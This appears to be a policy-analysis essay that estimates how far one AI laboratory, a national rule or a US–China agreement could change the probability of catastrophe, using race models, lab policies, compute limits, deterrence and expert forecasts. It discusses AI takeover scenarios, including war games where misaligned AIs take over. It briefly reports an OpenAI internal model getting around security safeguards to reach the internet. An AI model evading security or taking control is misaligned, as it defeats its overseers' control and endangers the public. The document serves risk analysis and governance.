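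A laboratory's effect on the probability of catastrophe can be very different from the risk its own model poses. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If nobody else would build anything like it, building it adds 10 percentage points to the total risk. Now suppose a rival would otherwise build a similar model, and only the first such model matters. The laboratory lowers the risk by 2 points if the rival's model would have a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, but raises it by 2 points if the rival is more careful and the chance would be 8%. To estimate its effect, the laboratory therefore has to estimate the risk of a model that it can't inspect and that may never exist.

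Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, similarly distinguishes absolute from marginal risk. Absolute risk is what remains from Anthropic's own systems after its safeguards. In a marginal risk analysis, the company argues that its systems add relatively little risk because other developers' systems pose risks anyway. If such an analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must join the chief executive in approving the risk report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a claim about absolute risk when it concludes that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Estimating how much those models shift the probability of catastrophe would also require knowing what would have happened without them.

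### Three factors

A laboratory has the most influence if it is ahead when the decisive system arrives. Its shift is then roughly

L × N × D,

where L is the chance that it leads at that time, N is the chance that rivals would not do the same thing anyway, and D is the change in the probability of catastrophe if both conditions hold.

Suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to release a powerful model now or to finish its safety work first. There is a 30% chance that it will be leading when it matters, and a 40% chance that no rival would soon release something equally dangerous. If both hold, an early release adds 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Releasing early therefore raises the overall risk by 0.3 × 0.4 × 10 = 1.2 percentage points. The table compares this with a lower and a higher case. All the figures are illustrative.

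| Case | Chance of leading | Chance that rivals would not do the same | Effect if both hold | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10% | 1 point | 0.01 points |
| Middle | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.2 points |
| High | 50% | 60% | 20 points | 6 points |

None of these inputs is absurd, but the highest result is 600 times the lowest. In the middle case, an early release causes an average of 96 million deaths if the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive. A concave valuation also applies in full to this shift in probability, as it does to any other.

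The formula leaves out the laboratory's effect on the risk when someone else leads, which has a probability of 70% in the middle case. If the laboratory publishes safety methods that lower a rival's risk by 1 point, it reduces the total by another 0.7 points. But if its presence in the race makes rivals hurry and adds 2 points to the risk when one of them leads, the total rises by 1.4 points. This exceeds the 1.2 points the laboratory cuts by waiting to release its own model, so it would make catastrophe more likely overall despite handling its own models well.

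### How much risk there is to remove

A laboratory can't remove more risk than exists, so the size of D depends on the baseline risk. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 5% chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction. Differently worded questions gave medians of 5% to 10%. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20%, but cautioned that such numbers are "all just gut feelings".

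Paul Christiano, whose 2013 essay raised the problem of correlated investments, now gives much higher figures for much shorter periods. He helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In 2023 he put the overall probability of an AI takeover at 22%, according to Longterm Wiki. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of a takeover within three years (Field 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*). By this he means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth, and that even a US president would be powerless to stop them. He said in the same lecture that if development continues as fast as possible, a takeover is "something like a coin flip" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*).

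In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put the risk for the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed without precautions that would slow them down. He was speaking as a private citizen.

These estimates are hard to compare because they cover different events and periods. A takeover would not necessarily kill everyone, for example, though Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. The estimates are also personal judgments that nobody can check against a record of past takeovers. The conditional figures are the most useful here. If the risk is about one half at full speed and lower with a slowdown, the difference is how much everyone who could slow AI down could together reduce the risk, and one laboratory controls only part of that reduction.

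### The race model

How much one laboratory can change the probability of catastrophe depends partly on how its competitors respond. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

1. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
2. Each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution).
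3. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus s wins the race.
4. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's skill, and the best team is ahead by Δ. If it chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth about s − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. It prefers to overtake if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader knows this and takes precautions only up to

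s = Δ/e,

or takes every precaution if its lead is greater than e. With a short lead it can afford very few.

The next table gives the model's probability of disaster for different numbers of teams when μ = 2 and e = 1.

| Teams | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
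| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

More teams mean shorter leads and fewer precautions. *Racing to the precipice* also reports that information about how close the teams are increases the danger. A team that knows it is just behind can see how much safety it would have to give up to win, and the leader has to respond.

The last column also shows how much one team could lower the risk by leaving the race. Its departure lowers the risk by about 11 percentage points if there are three teams, about 6 if there are five, and only 2 if there are ten. Reducing enmity can lower the risk more. With three teams, halving e lowers it from 53% to 32%, whereas removing one team lowers it only to 42%.

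Adding teams sometimes reduces the risk. When μ is 1, each team knows only its own skill, and the teams hardly mind losing to each other (e = 0.05), the risk falls from 37% with two teams to 31% with five. The best of five teams is likely to be more skilled than the best of two, so it can take more precautions.

The model assumes that disaster is certain if the winner takes no precautions, that there is only one winner, and that no team's safety research helps another. So its percentages aren't forecasts, and it is better evidence about the direction of the effects, especially the danger of a short lead.

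### Evidence for a large shift

Only a few companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the strongest models, so each has a substantial chance of leading at the decisive time. That lead could also become more important if each generation of models speeds up work on the next, because a gap of a few months might then grow instead of closing. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, though Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on models it expects rather than models it has observed.

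There is also some evidence that laboratories copy each other's precautions. Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of the kind described above, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 others that have since adopted similar ones. California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks for their laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

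The spread of these frameworks is good evidence of influence but weak evidence of how much they reduced risk. Some companies would probably have written one anyway as regulators took an interest, and a company can adopt a framework without becoming much safer.

Laboratories can also hold models back. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next models by at least six weeks and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on improving later ones. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got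 around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet.

### Evidence for a small shift

The same decisions may have little effect if competitors are close behind. Suppose a laboratory is three months ahead of its rivals and pauses while they carry on. A six-week pause delays the first dangerous system by six weeks, but a one-year pause delays it by only three months, because a rival then builds it.

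Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Constantin adds that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model only a day before Amodei announced the delay. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are Chinese and only some months behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

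Theft could make the gap even shorter. Christiano points out that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If a laboratory develops a dangerous method and then slows down for safety, someone else could steal the method and continue. Christiano wants laboratories to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, which he thinks would take at least months and possibly a year. He admits that few people share this view.

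Close rivals and weak security mainly reduce N, the formula's term for the chance that nobody else would do the same. They matter most for a long pause by one laboratory, something laboratories have become reluctant to promise. They matter less for safeguards that rivals copy, or for a short delay that gives a laboratory time to fix a known fault.

### What laboratories say about acting alone

In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It dropped that approach in February 2026. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic separates what it plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it won't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the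 least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

The change may be smaller than it looks. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee points out that the company had already warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

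Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

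Rivals are only a few months behind, so the condition about a clear lead probably doesn't hold now, and the six-week delay goes beyond what the policy requires. The delay may also have cost Anthropic less than it expected, since Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, though, and investors might react differently to a year-long delay.

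Anthropic's argument against pausing alone amounts to a claim that a lone pause would raise the probability of catastrophe. This could be true. If Anthropic's model would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 12% chance, giving up the lead would add 2 percentage points. But every laboratory can make the same argument, at most one of them can be the safest, and each has a commercial reason to believe it is. If Anthropic's estimate of its own risk in this example were 3 points too low, continuing would raise the probability of catastrophe by 1 point, even though Anthropic continued in order to reduce it.

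Amodei accepts that being in the lead gives Anthropic more influence over others but also accelerates the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks this is a bad trade. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that even the best of those practices are woefully inadequate. Amodei replies in effect that a company can also lead on safety without being first, though less powerfully. This defense is weaker than it seems, because it means that Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep some of its influence.

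OpenAI has put more emphasis on shared rules. In June 2026 it wrote that no single laboratory, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, as quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Read literally, this statement applies whatever OpenAI's rivals do. But OpenAI would have to judge for itself when a system threatened human control, and it would face the same pressure to conclude that its own system was safe enough.

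Amodei also rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Both companies want governments to set limits for everyone, which would make N much less important.

### Estimates per dollar and per researcher

A laboratory can also shift the probability of catastrophe by spending more on safety. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a 2021 working paper, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give a deliberately cautious estimate of the effect. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and judge that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Each $1 billion would therefore reduce the probability by at least 0.001 percentage points.

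In its baseline case, Jones's model of safety spending implies a much smaller effect, although it starts from a higher risk, 1%. If annual output is about $30 trillion, the first $1 billion lowers the risk by only about 0.00001 percentage points, almost a hundred times less than Greaves and MacAskill estimate.

If a researcher costs $1 million a year, Greaves and MacAskill's estimate implies that each one lowers the risk by one in 100 million a year. Anthropic is now moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. At that rate, a hundred of them would lower the risk by one in a million a year, or 0.0001 percentage points. If the initial risk is 10% instead of 0.1%, and the spending in the estimate still prevents 1% of catastrophes, they would lower it by 0.01 points a year. That is still less than a hundredth of the 1.2 points in the earlier example about releasing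 a model.

The gap arises partly because the inputs are invented, but it also reflects a real difference between the two kinds of choice. The spending estimates describe the effect of a little more work by a large field, whereas a laboratory's release decision may determine what happens with a dangerous system. A per-dollar figure therefore doesn't show that a release decision hardly matters.

The spending estimates have serious weaknesses even for their own purpose. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for how much money reduces risk is a judgment, not a measurement, and so is Jones's. Both estimates treat safety work as helpful, although some of it may make AI more useful and so speed up the race. The average effect of $1 billion may also be a poor guide to the value of one more researcher, which depends on how many others already work on the same problem and on whether a laboratory will use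 the results.

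## How much a government or a coalition can shift it

A laboratory that slows down alone leaves its rivals free to carry on. A government can slow every developer in its country at once, and a coalition of governments could slow nearly every developer in the world. This raises L and N in the formula L × N × D, because the government needs only one of its companies to be in the lead, and those companies can no longer replace each other.

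In the earlier example, one laboratory's decision shifted the risk by 1.2 percentage points. Suppose there is an 80% chance that some American company leads and a 60% chance that no foreign developer would do the same thing. If the risk still shifts by 10 points when both are true, a rule for all American companies shifts it by 0.8 × 0.6 × 10 = 4.8 points. These figures are also illustrative, and the rule can raise or lower the risk, because a bad rule also binds all of those companies.

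### What governments can do

A national rule delays superintelligence by little more than the country's lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If that company were less careful than the American ones, the pause could raise the risk.

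Daniel Kokotajlo is more hopeful about one country acting alone. His team wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that Chinese developers largely build on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. One rule he suggests would require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development.

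A common rule can also lead every company to make the same mistake. Suppose five companies each build a powerful AI, and any safety method has a 10% chance of failing. If one uncontrolled AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% with five independent methods and 10% with one compulsory method. But if the AIs that work properly can contain the others, a catastrophe requires all five to fail, and the risk is 1 in 100,000 with independent methods and still 10% with the compulsory one. Kokotajlo's own plan relies partly on independently trained AIs that monitor each other, which is a reason not to standardize too much.

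Governments can also restrict the specialized chips that developers need. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them, nearly all in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, reports an estimate by Kokotajlo's team that the US and Chinese governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors.

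But limits on computing power weaken as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose governments ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and ignore those below 10²². At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could do with 10²² operations what now takes 10²⁴. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

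Governments could even raise the risk if they restrict development but let companies keep buying chips. The world's computing capacity for AI doubles about every seven months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that 80,000 Hours cites. If that continued and an agreement collapsed after four years, developers would resume the race with over a hundred times as much computing power. Kokotajlo therefore wants any data centers built during an agreement to be easy to destroy. For example, the United States could build its new ones in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could shut down the other's without attacking its territory.

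Paying for safety research is the least intrusive measure, but probably a weak one on its own. In Jones's baseline, spending almost a sixth of output on it for ten years lowers the risk by only a third of a percentage point. Researchers also need time to use the money. Kokotajlo doubts that a few months would be enough to align superintelligence, even with help from expert-level AIs, so public funding should achieve more if governments also slow development. Governments might do better to buy equipment for checking what data centers are doing. Kokotajlo estimates that the first devices would cost less than $10 billion in total. Without them, inspectors could still confirm that chips were switched off, but switching them off would also stop companies from serving their customers.

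Finally, governments can give developers less reason to race. In the race model, halving the enmity between three teams reduced the risk more than removing one of them. A verified agreement might have a similar effect, because neither side would have to fear that the other was secretly pulling ahead. However, teams in that model take fewer precautions when they know how close their rivals are. This doesn't matter while an agreement enforces precautions, but if the agreement collapsed, each side would know exactly how small its lead was and might take fewer precautions as a result.

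### Halting development or slowing it down

Scher and colleagues propose a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since governments strictly control far smaller dangers, such as nuclear accidents. If the agreement covered only those two countries, others would catch up in a couple of years, so members would have to enforce it everywhere.

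The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². The 10²⁴ limit is low enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about four times as much computation. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Members would also ban research towards superintelligence and use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services to check that nobody was doing it. They would put export controls and sanctions on countries that refused to cooperate, and could go further if a project came close to success. People could keep using existing AI, and companies could keep developing narrow products such as self-driving cars.

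The halt might last for decades, until alignment researchers had a record of solving such problems and agreed that their methods worked. It would remove most of the risk from AI while it held, but its critics mainly doubt that it would hold. Astral Codex Ten points out that the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The risk from other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would also accumulate during a long delay.

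Kokotajlo prefers a slower race, which his team calls Plan A. Companies would publish their research methods, and both governments would raise the permitted level of AI capability together. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when AIs are as good as the best human experts, keep those AIs in secure data centers, and use them for alignment research.

Suppose any agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. It then has a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 21% chance of lasting thirty. If alignment takes thirty years without help from AI and ten years with it, the slower race is almost three times as likely to last long enough. But to get that help, governments would have to run large numbers of expert-level AIs before anyone knew how to align them reliably. Scher and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to depend on such help, because early systems may be too weak to solve the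 problem or may not be trustworthy themselves. Kokotajlo says he might favor a complete shutdown if he were convinced that governments could keep an agreement stable for decades.

Both plans would give governments more power over research. Scher and colleagues answer that perhaps ten people or fewer would otherwise control superintelligence, if anyone did. This is a good reason to prefer an agreement to an unregulated race, but it doesn't show that governments would give up their new powers afterwards. Scher and colleagues also concede that leaders might someday discover a secret project and have to choose between letting it win and leaving the agreement so they could race against it.

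### Deterrence

States can also slow each other down without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a situation called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Major powers can already sabotage each other's AI projects, for example with cyberattacks. A state that expects its rivals to disable any project that threatens them has less reason to start one. The paper compares this to nuclear deterrence and presents it as an analysis of the incentives states already have, not a call for attacks.

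*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising because it would slow both sides, but objects that it would probably only delay progress and that sabotage could escalate into war. The paper adds that if developers learned to protect their projects from hacking and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Deterrence therefore conflicts with Christiano's advice that laboratories improve their security, because better security also weakens the threat that keeps states from racing.

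How much risk of war is worth accepting depends on how bad the war would be. Suppose deterrence lowers the chance of extinction by 3 percentage points but adds a 2-point chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, deterrence would save 240 million lives on average, and the added risk of war would take 16 million. If the war would also cause extinction, deterrence would lower the total risk of extinction by only 1 point, and a 3-point chance of war would cancel the benefit. Deterrence also doesn't oblige anyone to use the extra time for safety work.

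### What governments have done so far

In September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on the safety of the most capable models. It provides for internal controls and monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The commitments are voluntary, although Congress could later turn them into law. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

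The accord covers most of the leading American developers, so a company that takes these precautions has less reason to fear that a domestic rival will skip them. But it doesn't slow anyone down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The audits will reduce the risk only if the auditors find serious problems and the companies fix them. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their research methods because he doesn't think ordinary auditors are enough.

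The American government has already imposed a binding order on an AI company. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that on June 12, 2026, the government used export controls to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order restricted who could use two finished models but did not limit the training of more dangerous ones. California and New York also have binding laws, but these draw on the companies' own frameworks, so they probably require more of a careless newcomer than of the leading laboratories.

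Neither the accord nor the June order limits what a Chinese developer can build. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of anything like Plan A at 5% to 20%.

### Estimates that depend on political will

Kokotajlo's team describes five courses that an American president might take, which differ in how much the government is willing to do:

- Plan D: the companies race as fast as they can.
- Plan C: the government imposes modest rules, which cost a few months at most so that the country stays ahead of China.
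- Plan B: it also tries to hold China back, for instance through sabotage.
- Plan A: it agrees a verified slowdown with China.
- Plan S: it joins other countries in shutting down AI development.

Kokotajlo thinks that people are more likely than not to lose control of AI in the present race. He puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%. He worries mostly that regulators would approve a dangerous system by mistake, especially in the early years, or that the agreement would break down. If losing control would be a total catastrophe, his estimates imply that the risk is more than 35 percentage points lower under Plan A.

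The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much lower figures. In May and June 2026 the institute asked AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts considered two scenarios, slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median answers.

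| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The difference by 2100 is 8 points. The panel is much less worried than Kokotajlo, but it also thinks the more dangerous course carries several times the risk of the safer one.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, another study by the institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, given various AI capabilities and safeguards. Such questions are more useful to a government than questions about the speed of progress, because a government can choose a safeguard.

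### Why the differences are weak evidence

The 8 points may not measure what a government would gain by slowing AI down, because experts who imagine slow progress may be imagining that powerful AI turned out to be hard to build. If a government instead held back a technology that was easy to build, the danger would return as soon as the government's rules failed. The institute says only that its scenarios help to "partially identify" the additional risk.

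A similar problem affects estimates that depend on political will. A world whose governments reach a demanding agreement probably has more competent officials and more careful companies, so it might be safer even without the agreement. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, or careless, with a 50% risk, and an agreement would change neither figure. If governments reach an agreement in 18% of careful worlds and 2% of careless ones, the risk is 14% in worlds with an agreement and 32% in worlds without. The agreement appears to reduce the risk by 18 percentage points, even though it has no effect.

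The error can also go the other way, because governments may act only once AI is visibly dangerous. Suppose an agreement would lower the risk from 60% to 40% in a dangerous world and from 10% to 5% in a safer one, and the two worlds are equally likely. If governments reach an agreement in 18% of dangerous worlds and 2% of safer ones, the average risk is 36.5% in worlds with an agreement and 32.8% in worlds without one. Comparing those two figures makes the agreement look harmful, although it would reduce the risk in both kinds of world, by an average of 12.5 percentage points.

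Kokotajlo's 15% probably makes Plan A look more effective than it is. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the scenario assumes that America makes only good choices, while other countries behave realistically. A government that wise would also lower the risk under Plan B or Plan C, so we shouldn't attribute the whole difference to the plan.

Kokotajlo's team has also run about a hundred war games, which avoid part of this problem because the organizers decide at the start whether the United States and China want an agreement. About ten began with both countries wanting one, and Kokotajlo reports that these ended much better on average. But the results depend on the players' judgment, and the person playing the AIs often decides whether they are aligned. In roughly two of the ten, governments restricted computing power without making much progress on alignment, a new administration lifted the limits,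 and misaligned AIs took over. In another, the AIs were aligned but the American president became a dictator.

### Four actors compared

The next table gives rough estimates of how far each actor could lower the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points. The first two rows use figures from the previous section. In the third row, the low case assumes a 50% chance that an American company leads, a 20% chance that no foreign developer would do the same thing, and an effect of 1 point if both hold. The high case assumes 90%, 80% and 20 points. For the US–China agreement, the low case assumes 90%, 50% and 1 point. The other two cases use the panel's gap of 8 points and Kokotajlo's gap of 35, although neither gap measures a causal effect.

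| Actor and choice | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher's work for a year | 0.00000001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| One laboratory's decision to delay a release | 0.01 | 1.2 | 6 |
| An American rule for all domestic developers | 0.1 | 4.8 | 14 |
| A US–China agreement | 0.5 | 8 | 35 |

In the middle case, the agreement lowers the risk about seven times as much as the laboratory does and eight million times as much as the researcher does. But a researcher might also help bring about an agreement. If the agreement would lower the risk by 8 points, raising its probability by one in a million would lower the risk by 0.000008 points, eight times as much as the researcher's year of safety work.

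Each of these choices could also raise the risk, and the larger actors can do more damage. The researcher will almost certainly make no difference, though her work might speed up the race slightly. A laboratory that delays may hand the lead to a less careful rival, and a state that acts alone may hand it to a less careful country or provoke sabotage. A US–China agreement could lead to safe superintelligence, a faster race if the agreement collapses, or a dictatorship that no outside power can challenge.

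A coalition also changes what the possible futures contain, whereas the researcher leaves them almost unchanged and only makes some of them very slightly more likely. Even if a thirty-year halt had no effect on the chance of extinction, it would determine which medicines billions of people could get, what work they did and how much power their governments had over them. Very little of the world's future value would be left in W, the part the choice doesn't affect.
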